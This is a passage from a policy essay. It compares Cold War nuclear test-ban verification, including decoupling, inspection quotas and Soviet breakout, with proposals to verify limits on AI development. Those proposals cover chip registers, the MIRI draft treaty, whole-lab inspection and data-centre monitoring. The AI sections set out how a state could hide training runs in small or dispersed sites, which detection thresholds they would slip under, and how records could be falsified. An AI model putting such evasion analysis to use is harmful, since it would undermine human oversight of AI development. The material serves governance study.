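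In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests with a magnitude of at least 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted the threshold but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Because of the geological difference, magnitude 4.75 turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so the threshold would have restricted Soviet tests far more than American ones.

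### The big hole

Edward Teller, the physicist most associated with the hydrogen bomb, objected that the experts had asked how well they could detect an ordinary explosion, when a country that cheated would try to hide its tests. "In the contest between the bootlegger and the police," he wrote in 1958, "the bootlegger has a great advantage." At his suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, looked for ways to conceal a test.

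Albert Latter and his colleagues proposed hiding a test by setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes its surroundings, which produces strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex and spring back without breaking. Latter predicted that this effect, called decoupling, could make the waves up to 300 times smaller, so a 300-kiloton bomb could pass for a one-kiloton one.

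Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a test ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory at Geneva. He recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money finding ways to break it. It would do so because a treaty has to work even if one side tries to break it, but the Soviet delegates could also see that Latter opposed a ban and had written a book with Teller.

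The theory was partly right. On 22 October 1964, according to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022), American scientists exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb called Salmon in a salt dome, 2,710 feet underground. It left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In December 1966 they exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling, inside the cavity. Its seismic waves were about 72 times smaller than those of the same bomb packed in salt, a reduction about a quarter as large as Latter had first suggested. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that a calculation made just before the test had predicted a factor of 125.

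Seismologists later found that a Y-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, or 5.0 for 5 kilotons. Because magnitude is logarithmic, making the waves 70 times smaller lowers the magnitude by log 70, or about 1.8. The formula for Nevada is 3.92 + 0.81 log Y.

| A 5-kiloton test | Magnitude in Nevada | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 4.5 | 5.0 |
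| Decoupled by a factor of 70, as measured | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Decoupled by a factor of 300, as Latter predicted | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The table is only a rough guide, because a suitable cavity would probably be in salt at another site. But the National Research Council's estimates for a Soviet salt dome also imply a magnitude of about 3.1 for a decoupled 5-kiloton test.

In March 1962 British and American experts thought that Western stations could detect Soviet events down to magnitude 4.75 or slightly less, and that the Geneva system would reach 3.75, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). By these figures, Western stations could have detected an ordinary 5-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk without any posts on Soviet soil, but even the full Geneva system would have missed a decoupled one. Richards and Zavales believe the system would have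 reached about magnitude 3, in which case it might barely have detected the decoupled test, though not necessarily identified it.

The cheat would also have to build the cavity. Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion would require a sphere about 73 metres across and 900 metres down, with a volume of roughly 200,000 cubic metres. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times as much fresh water as the salt removed. Engineers would then have to dispose of the brine, pump out the cavity and hope it did not collapse, all without anybody noticing. The Americans struggled to build a cavity even in the open. In 1962 they planned one for a test of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

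The Soviet Union had an easier method, because it could reuse a cavity left by an earlier bomb. In 1976 it set off a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across. The bomb was too powerful for the cavity, so the seismic waves were only 12 to 15 times smaller than usual, and stations as far away as Canada recorded them. Making the cavity had required a 64-kiloton explosion, which was widely noticed.

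Decoupling was still a very useful argument for Teller, because however good the instruments became, he could always imagine a smaller bomb or a hole that would muffle it better. In January 1963 he told Republican congressmen that the latest Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced moratorium. That summer he also opposed the treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, although decoupling was irrelevant to it. He told senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of its weapons, so even perfect verification would probably not have changed his mind.

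### Seven inspections or three

In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to visit some 30 per cent of the unidentified events. Moscow offered three in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reduced the American demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Khrushchev would not go above three.

Randall Forsberg learned about this later, while working as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the Freeze, she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" The question was sensible, and simple arithmetic shows what a compromise would have achieved.

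By August 1962, American scientists expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of at least magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12, including any secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit and always recognise a test site when they reach one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
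| Three | 25% | 45% |
| Five | 42% | 68% |
| Seven | 58% | 85% |

Real inspectors would start with the most suspicious events, so they might do better than this, but they might also fail to find the right spot. Five inspections would have given Moscow a good reason not to cheat, unless it could decouple its tests so well that they never appeared on the list, in which case seven would not have helped much either.

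Soviet leaders regarded every inspection as a chance for Western officers to look around a closed country. They had reason to worry, because secrecy had helped Khrushchev hide how few long-range missiles he had. In 1960 the Pentagon sponsored a study of how to install 21 control posts in the Soviet Union, and the resulting plan had Americans building large airfields there. The secretary of state was horrified, and officials soon dropped the plan.

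Khrushchev also believed he had already compromised. He thought an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. When Kennedy asked for more than three, Khrushchev felt the Americans had tricked him.

Kennedy could not easily compromise either. He needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and critics had watched his demand for inspections fall from 20 to seven. Better data justified much of the reduction, since seismologists had cut their estimate of strong, shallow Soviet earthquakes from 100 a year to about 40. But a senator who distrusted Moscow could easily see it as a retreat. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a complete ban even if Moscow had accepted the American number. Many Americans took Moscow's preference for a low quota as a sign that it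 had something to hide, and Soviet leaders suspected that Washington wanted a high one so it could spy. A compromise number would not have removed either suspicion. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and provided for no inspections.

### Moscow breaks out

After two last Soviet explosions in early November 1958, both countries observed an informal moratorium for almost three years while diplomats argued about secret tests. No control posts or inspectors monitored it. The first Soviet underground nuclear explosion that Richards and Zavales list took place on 11 October 1961, after the moratorium had ended. So Moscow apparently did not test underground in secret when it had the best opportunity, though it may not yet have known how.

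The Soviet Union abandoned the moratorium openly. On 31 August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, citing French tests and the crisis over Berlin. The tests began the next day and became its largest series up to then. On 30 October it exploded the most powerful bomb in history, which Americans estimated at 58 megatons.

This was breakout, which means leaving an agreement suddenly, after preparing to move faster than the other side can respond. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing for months. American laboratories had not even had permission to buy cable, in case it looked as though the United States was about to resume testing. They managed a small underground test within about two weeks, but the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. A panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had made sizeable gains and had done much of the preliminary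 research during the moratorium.

The episode both supports and weakens premise 2. Moscow exploited a period of restraint, but it did so without cheating, so better seismometers would have made no difference. The answer to breakout is to be ready to resume testing. In 1963 the American military chiefs supported the partial treaty only on condition that the laboratories stayed open and the United States could restart atmospheric tests promptly.

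Carl Duckett, a former senior CIA official, raised the same problem with the Freeze in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hearings* (1982). He worried that the Soviets could develop a new guidance system in their space programme and fit it to missiles within months of leaving an agreement. Forsberg replied that she knew of no advance in weapons technology that would significantly alter the military balance. The physicist Richard Garwin was similarly relaxed about nuclear tests, saying that if the Soviets broke out and tested something new, American scientists would get to work as well. But he thought a freeze with a fixed end date was dangerous, because both sides would spend it preparing for its end.

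### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By the 1980s Western stations could detect very small Soviet tests from abroad. In July 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. Stations inside the Soviet Union would be more useful for identifying events, especially if someone tried to muffle them, but American scientists had never monitored the test site from nearby.

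On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each country would have three seismic stations near its main test site. Soviet and American scientists would run the stations jointly and publish the data. The Americans set up their first instruments near Semipalatinsk that July. There were no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun a moratorium the year before, but Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of known size so that the Americans could learn how well the local rock transmitted seismic waves.

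The ground transmitted seismic waves very well. One station clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tons from 255 kilometres away, while waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were also arriving. By the National Research Council's rule of thumb, a decoupled 5-kiloton test looks like an ordinary explosion of about 70 tons. A good network of stations inside the country might therefore detect one, but seismologists would still have to show that it was not a mining blast.

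The project had a larger effect on politics. For years opponents of a ban had said that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its tests, and now a private group had scientists in the Soviet Union. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above one kiloton if Moscow stopped its own and accepted American monitoring. Congress dropped the measure before it became law. In July 1987 Moscow invited American government scientists to measure a Soviet nuclear test, and by January 1988 official teams were visiting each other's sites.

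Moscow still controlled what the Americans could record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made them switch off their instruments during the explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that specialists disagreed about how far results from one area with excellent rock for seismic monitoring applied to the rest of the Soviet Union.

It concluded that the United States could already monitor tests above 10 kilotons with confidence, whatever the Soviets did to hide them. Most experts thought that stations inside the Soviet Union, together with strict rules on large chemical explosions, would lower that limit to about 5 kilotons. Below one or two kilotons, nobody could be sure of identifying a decoupled test.

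The Reagan administration wanted better verification, but it also said that some testing would be necessary for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. That objection would have remained even if the NRDC's seismometers had shown that a test ban could be verified.

### How much cheating would matter?

The survey article *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small explosions. The physicist Sidney Drell later told the Senate that such a treaty "can be effectively verified". Both can be right, because effective verification does not require catching every test. In a book for SIPRI, the physicist Allan Krass set out the most useful standard, which is that monitors should be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

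People then have to agree on what is significant. In a 1958 report that the State Department has published in part, an American government working group thought that, with a good monitoring system, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons by secret testing without a great risk of detection, except at small yields. Four years later a Pentagon panel was more worried about small tests. It estimated that the proposed system would miss tests below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock, and said that these would still let Soviet scientists study most of the important principles of weapon design.

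A weapons programme usually needs more than one test, and each extra test increases the risk of exposure. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, even though officials had warned that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. The chance that two such tests would both appear to be within the limit was about one in 1,600.

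False accusations are also a danger. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of that limit. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed it, but so did about the same number of American tests, and random errors would produce both results. Geology could cause much larger errors. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to Semipalatinsk without correcting for the difference in geology would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at about 470 kilotons.

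Still, there were reasons to distrust Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviets had repeatedly broken agreements in ways that mattered militarily, and that the risk of detection had not deterred them. It cited a new missile and a network of tracking radars. Moscow eventually admitted that one of its radars, near Krasnoyarsk, violated a treaty. Far more seriously, it signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. American satellites found the radar while it was being built, but the full extent of the biological programme emerged only after scientists defected.

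The Soviet record is a good reason to insist that a treaty include verification, but not to reject one that does. The value of a secret test also depends on the weapons the other side already has. Garwin asked in 1982 what advantage the Soviets could gain from one while the United States still had many working nuclear weapons.

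## Could AI development be hidden? Chips, data centres and inspectors

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from another continent, but training an AI model produces no such signal, and the finished model is a file that would fit on a few portable disks. A government that suspected its rival of secret training would have to look for the resources used, mainly chips and electricity.

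### Why inspectors would count chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, lists compute among the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. AI chips also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a smaller chip industry of its own, so inspectors would have to visit factories there too, but they could count most new chips as they left the production line. The negotiators at Geneva had nothing comparable to count, since a secret test requires only one bomb out of thousands.

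Counting chips does not show what they are used for. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and the two kinds of data centre look alike from the road. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites so no single building stands out. As researchers find better methods, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls, by a factor of about three a year on one common estimate. A hundred chips that are harmless today may therefore be dangerous in a few years.

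Many existing chips are also missing from American records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had supplied China with chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's computing power. (Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, as a unit of computing power.) The 90 per cent range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, a guess it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

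China's total supply of AI chips is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If Beijing declared 2 million, an American official could not tell from these figures whether the declaration was complete or more than 2 million short.

### The MIRI draft agreement

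The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty based on counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues set the limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the calculations a chip performs. Governments would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a million billion billion operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A developer who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anybody could do smaller runs freely.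 The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

Next, each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared site open to inspection. It would submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until somebody had witnessed their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and none would go to countries outside the agreement. Any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

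At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun work that the operators said they had done. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, since better methods would let developers train more powerful systems within the limits. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them. This ban looks like the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a researcher can have an idea without any equipment and test it in a run too small to need approval.

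Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. These measures might frighten a small country, but neither Washington nor Beijing could safely use force against the other, so the main penalty between them would be the end of the agreement.

The draft may also revive the Geneva dispute over whether a country could veto an inspection. Scher and colleagues propose that a council approve "challenge inspections", or visits to suspect sites. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions would require consensus. If approving a challenge inspection counts as a proactive decision, China could block a visit to a Chinese site.

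### How large would a hidden site have to be?

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, half its top speed at low numerical precision. At that rate, a run of F operations on N chips takes F / (N × 10^15) seconds. A developer with 16 chips, the largest cluster that could stay off the register, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned 10^24.

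The table applies the same formula to larger sites. The last column uses 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two rival proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Chips at the hidden site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |
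| 100,000 H100s | 100 to 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hundred H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Nvidia's newer B200 has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so a single rack of 72 could break MIRI's limit in about two months. Breaking the looser limit within a year would take tens of thousands of H100s.

Breaking the stricter limit would achieve little at first. With 2025 methods, a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model on a smaller scale than DeepSeek's V3, and Scher and colleagues do not expect it to be dangerous. They set the limit well below the level they fear so that an inspector could miss a small violation without disaster. This resembles Krass's standard for nuclear monitoring, under which monitors need to catch only militarily significant violations in time.

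But the margin shrinks as algorithms and chips improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, 100 chips could do the work of today's 100,000 in a little over six years. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, the two trends cut the power needed by almost a factor of five a year. A project that needs 130 megawatts today would need less than 10 within two years, if research continued and the cheat could get the newest chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, since an agreement that didn't would become harder to verify every year.

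The table also shows how quickly a country could break out. Because the draft allows chips to keep running existing models, a government could expel the inspectors from one large declared site and exceed the limit the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout might leave too little time to react. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade, but it would end most of the useful work AI now does.

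### The chances of finding one

In the most careful public analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten find that whether a data centre can be hidden depends heavily on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but needs a building of only some 2,000 square metres, and rows of cooling towers beside such a small building look odd from above. One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and at 100, the site can't be distinguished from the outside.

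Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw unusually steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres used more than 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors made 700 random visits a year among 20,000 sites, they would have a 3.5 per cent chance of visiting any particular one that year, and a secret site might not be on their list.

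All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult. A government might even power such a site with a naval reactor, since some generate more than 100 megawatts. However, the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may see things that academics with commercial satellite pictures cannot.

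Researchers have also used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten very large secret sites.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's scenario for a deal between America and China, in which the two governments find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The forecasters assume that America enforces the deal competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts. The figure is so high, according to Rodriguez and Cox, because about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

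The missing 1.5 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents comes to 300,000, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in under six weeks. The forecasters think a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They can accept the risk because, in their plan, America and China keep developing AI together under supervision, so the secret project would be competing against far larger open ones. Under MIRI's halt, the same hidden chips would be much more dangerous because the open projects would have stopped.

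### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need no new technology to verify a slowdown. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question employees and examine the machines, but could not change anything.

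AI companies already log their experiments to keep track of compute, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector could use an AI model to search these records for suspicious work and investigate anything it flags. Inspectors could then enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors without supervision, or a limit on which abilities further training may improve.

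The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal them anyway, by hacking or recruiting employees, and that researchers already carry ideas from one company to another. They are right that secrecy is weak, but an inspector with full access could learn more than a thief because he can ask for explanations. America would probably lose more than China, because it has more secrets worth taking. For anybody who accepts premise 1, whole-lab inspection could close the gap that the slowdown was supposed to preserve.

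Choussat and Khoja also point out that Russian and American inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. The inspectors could confirm the count without learning how to build a better bomb. But the logs that show whether an AI company is obeying the rules also show how it trains its models.

Inspectors would see only the laboratories they knew about, so Choussat and Khoja would still rely on chip records to reveal secret projects. They are confident that auditors could measure how many chips exist, which seems justified for new production but less so for chips that smugglers have already sold.

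### Checks that reveal less

Engineers are trying to build checks that prove what chips are doing without exposing everything else. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such check. The operator of a data centre would commit in advance to a record of all its work that it could not later alter. Inspectors would pick a small random sample of entries and have a trusted machine repeat the calculations. If one entry in a hundred were false, checking 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. An honest operator would lose little computing time.

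Operators would also want to know that the inspectors' equipment was not leaking their secrets. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that at 5,000 bits a second, a thief would need more than three years to copy a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Ideas would be easier to steal, because a page of text explaining a new training method would take about five seconds at the same rate.

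A cheaper approach is to restrict the traffic between servers. Ordinary training requires servers to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers customers sends mostly text. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that this may do little to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of reinforcement learning involves running the model, so it looks like ordinary use.

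None of these systems is ready for a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips with ideal built-in controls, while Plan A estimates that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a group of public and private bodies build a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of AI.

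### The Nvidia dispute

China has already objected to one possible form of chip monitoring. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The United States had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. China later restricted imports of the H20, as Epoch AI notes.

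Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its alarm may have been partly commercial. The complaint still matters for verification, because a chip that reports its location to a treaty inspector could also report it to an American military planner. The MIRI draft even lists remote deactivation among its possible checks. Scher and colleagues would give that power to the joint council, but a Chinese official would want to be very sure that nobody else could use it.

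American officials have a similar worry in reverse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on important components made in Chinese factories, and that many of these could be compromised. If each side suspects the other's hardware, neither will trust a monitoring device the other has made. Soviet and American scientists could safely share the seismic stations in Kazakhstan because a seismometer beside a test site reveals little except tremors. But a device inside a data centre sits next to secrets, so engineers from both countries would have to inspect its design as well as its readings.

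### Seismometers and satellites

The test-ban negotiators would have recognised most of these problems, though some are harder for AI and others easier.

| Nuclear test ban | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves from an explosion | Heat, cooling equipment and power use | A data centre gives off its signals for months, but they do not travel through the Earth |
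| Earthquakes that resemble tests | Ordinary data centres and other steady users of power | A violation can happen inside an ordinary data centre |
| The magnitude 4.75 threshold | About 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s | The computing needed for a dangerous model falls over time |
| A cavity that muffles the bomb | Many small sites | Small sites need no unusual engineering |
| Three or seven inspections a year | Permanent inspectors and challenge inspections | A few visits a year would show little about how chips are used |

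AI models can be copied, which creates a problem that test-ban monitoring does not have. A country had to carry out a secret nuclear test to benefit from it, whereas a country that steals a finished model gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips used to train it. Inspectors who found no illegal training could therefore still miss an illegal model, although its owner would need chips to run it on a large scale.

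Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not ban underground tests, as a precedent for starting with the largest sites. Governments could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, then deal with smaller ones as their methods improved. The delay would give anyone cheating time to move chips into smaller buildings. But an agreement covering only large sites would still slow the most expensive training, which may be the most dangerous for now.

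### The case for expecting failure

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that checking who uses American chips, and for what, is "nearly impossible" once they are in China. That conclusion applies to ordinary trade, in which inspectors have no right to enter the buildings where the chips are used. Sceptics would still have a strong argument if inspectors had that right.

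Satellites and electricity records can't reveal small AI sites, so detecting them depends on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes and careful records of each chip's owners could detect even small clusters. But the Chinese government controls the police and the press, and could punish whistleblowers or falsify the records. As with the Soviet biological weapons programme, outsiders might learn the truth only when insiders defected.

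A secret AI project might also leave a rival less time to respond. A country caught testing bombs in secret would have gained some knowledge, but its rival would still have had thousands of warheads. If a secret AI project produced a system that could improve itself, the project might go from harmless to decisive within months. The other government might have to decide whether to abandon the agreement based on an unexplained power bill or a defector's story, and by then it might be too far behind to catch up.

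This argument is very strong against a total halt lasting decades, particularly if nobody can stop research from reducing the computing power needed. It is much weaker against a slowdown of a few years while both countries keep running large supervised projects, because a secret project would have to overtake them with a small fraction of their chips. A government that cheated would also have to believe it could control the AI it built. If it had signed because it feared losing control, it would have less reason to take that risk, though its generals might disagree.

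China would also have reason to worry about hidden chips. If inspectors missed the same percentage of chips in both countries, the United States could hide about nine times as many as China, given Parrack's estimate of the American lead in compute.

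## Is losing to the rival worse than the danger itself?

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is cheating, but whether the government would itself gain by cheating depends on how it compares winning the race, losing it, and a disaster that ruins both sides. Premise 3 is about this comparison.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 points to a country, losing costs it 10, and a shared disaster costs each side 90. If neither country races, both score 0. If one races alone, it wins unless there is a disaster, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster whenever anybody races, a country can expect these average scores:

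| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −14 |
| Country races | +5 | −4.5 |

Racing gives the better score in both columns, so the country should race no matter what it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −4.5, when mutual restraint would have given them 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint fails unless somebody can punish the country that breaks its word.

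The scores change if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −26 |
| Country races | −10 | −18 |

Each country now prefers to hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, but it still does better to race if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

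The turning point is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, where racing alone scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. More generally, if disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the turning point is a probability of 1/(1 + k). The model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher. The essay puts the turning point at 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more. One reader objected that a leader who expects AI to save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the turning point.

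The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back does not expect to lose. But the worse losing would be, the more trust the country needs before it holds back. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 10-point penalty for losing, holding back is the better choice if the country thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If the penalty is 50 points, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. A mutual agreement can still be worthwhile when a country fears defeat, but good verification becomes more important.

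*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that fits a slowdown better than a halt, because it assumes that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence. Each country chooses between a careful pace and a hasty one. Haste improves a country's chance of being first but imposes a risk on both. Suppose a careful country has a 50 per cent chance of beating another careful one, but only a 30 per cent chance of beating a hasty one. Haste is then worthwhile only if the expected harm from disaster is less than a fifth of the difference in value between coming first and coming second.

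They also assume that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, and note that changing this would change the game. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 per cent if one country races alone but 20 per cent if two race each other and cut corners. With the original scores, a country whose rival is racing gets −14 by holding back and −18 by joining in, so it should let the rival win. The decision now depends on premise 3, though, because the country should race if losing costs more than about 17 points.

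What leaders believe about the risk matters as much as the risk itself. If American leaders think the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and Chinese leaders think it is 5 per cent, China will race whatever America does, and America will race too because it knows this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". Mutual restraint needs evidence that can persuade two hostile governments. In 1983 a group of American scientists thought they had found such evidence.

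### Nuclear winter

Earlier estimates of deaths in a nuclear war focused on blast, fire and radiation. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars. Sagan wrote in his magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that the group had tested its methods against the measured cooling from volcanic eruptions.

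Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. They modelled several dozen possible wars. In the main one, 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons burned 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and a much larger area of suburbs. Soot high in the air would absorb sunlight, heating the air around it and leaving the ground cold and dark. In many of the larger wars, smoke and dust would encircle the Earth within two weeks, cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even a war using less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal, all of it on city centres, would have severe effects.

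The model let smoke move up and down but not sideways, so no wind could bring in milder air from the oceans. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) thought that a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, but that the remaining cooling would still be disastrous. A temperature drop of 12 to 15 degrees would wipe out American wheat and maize.

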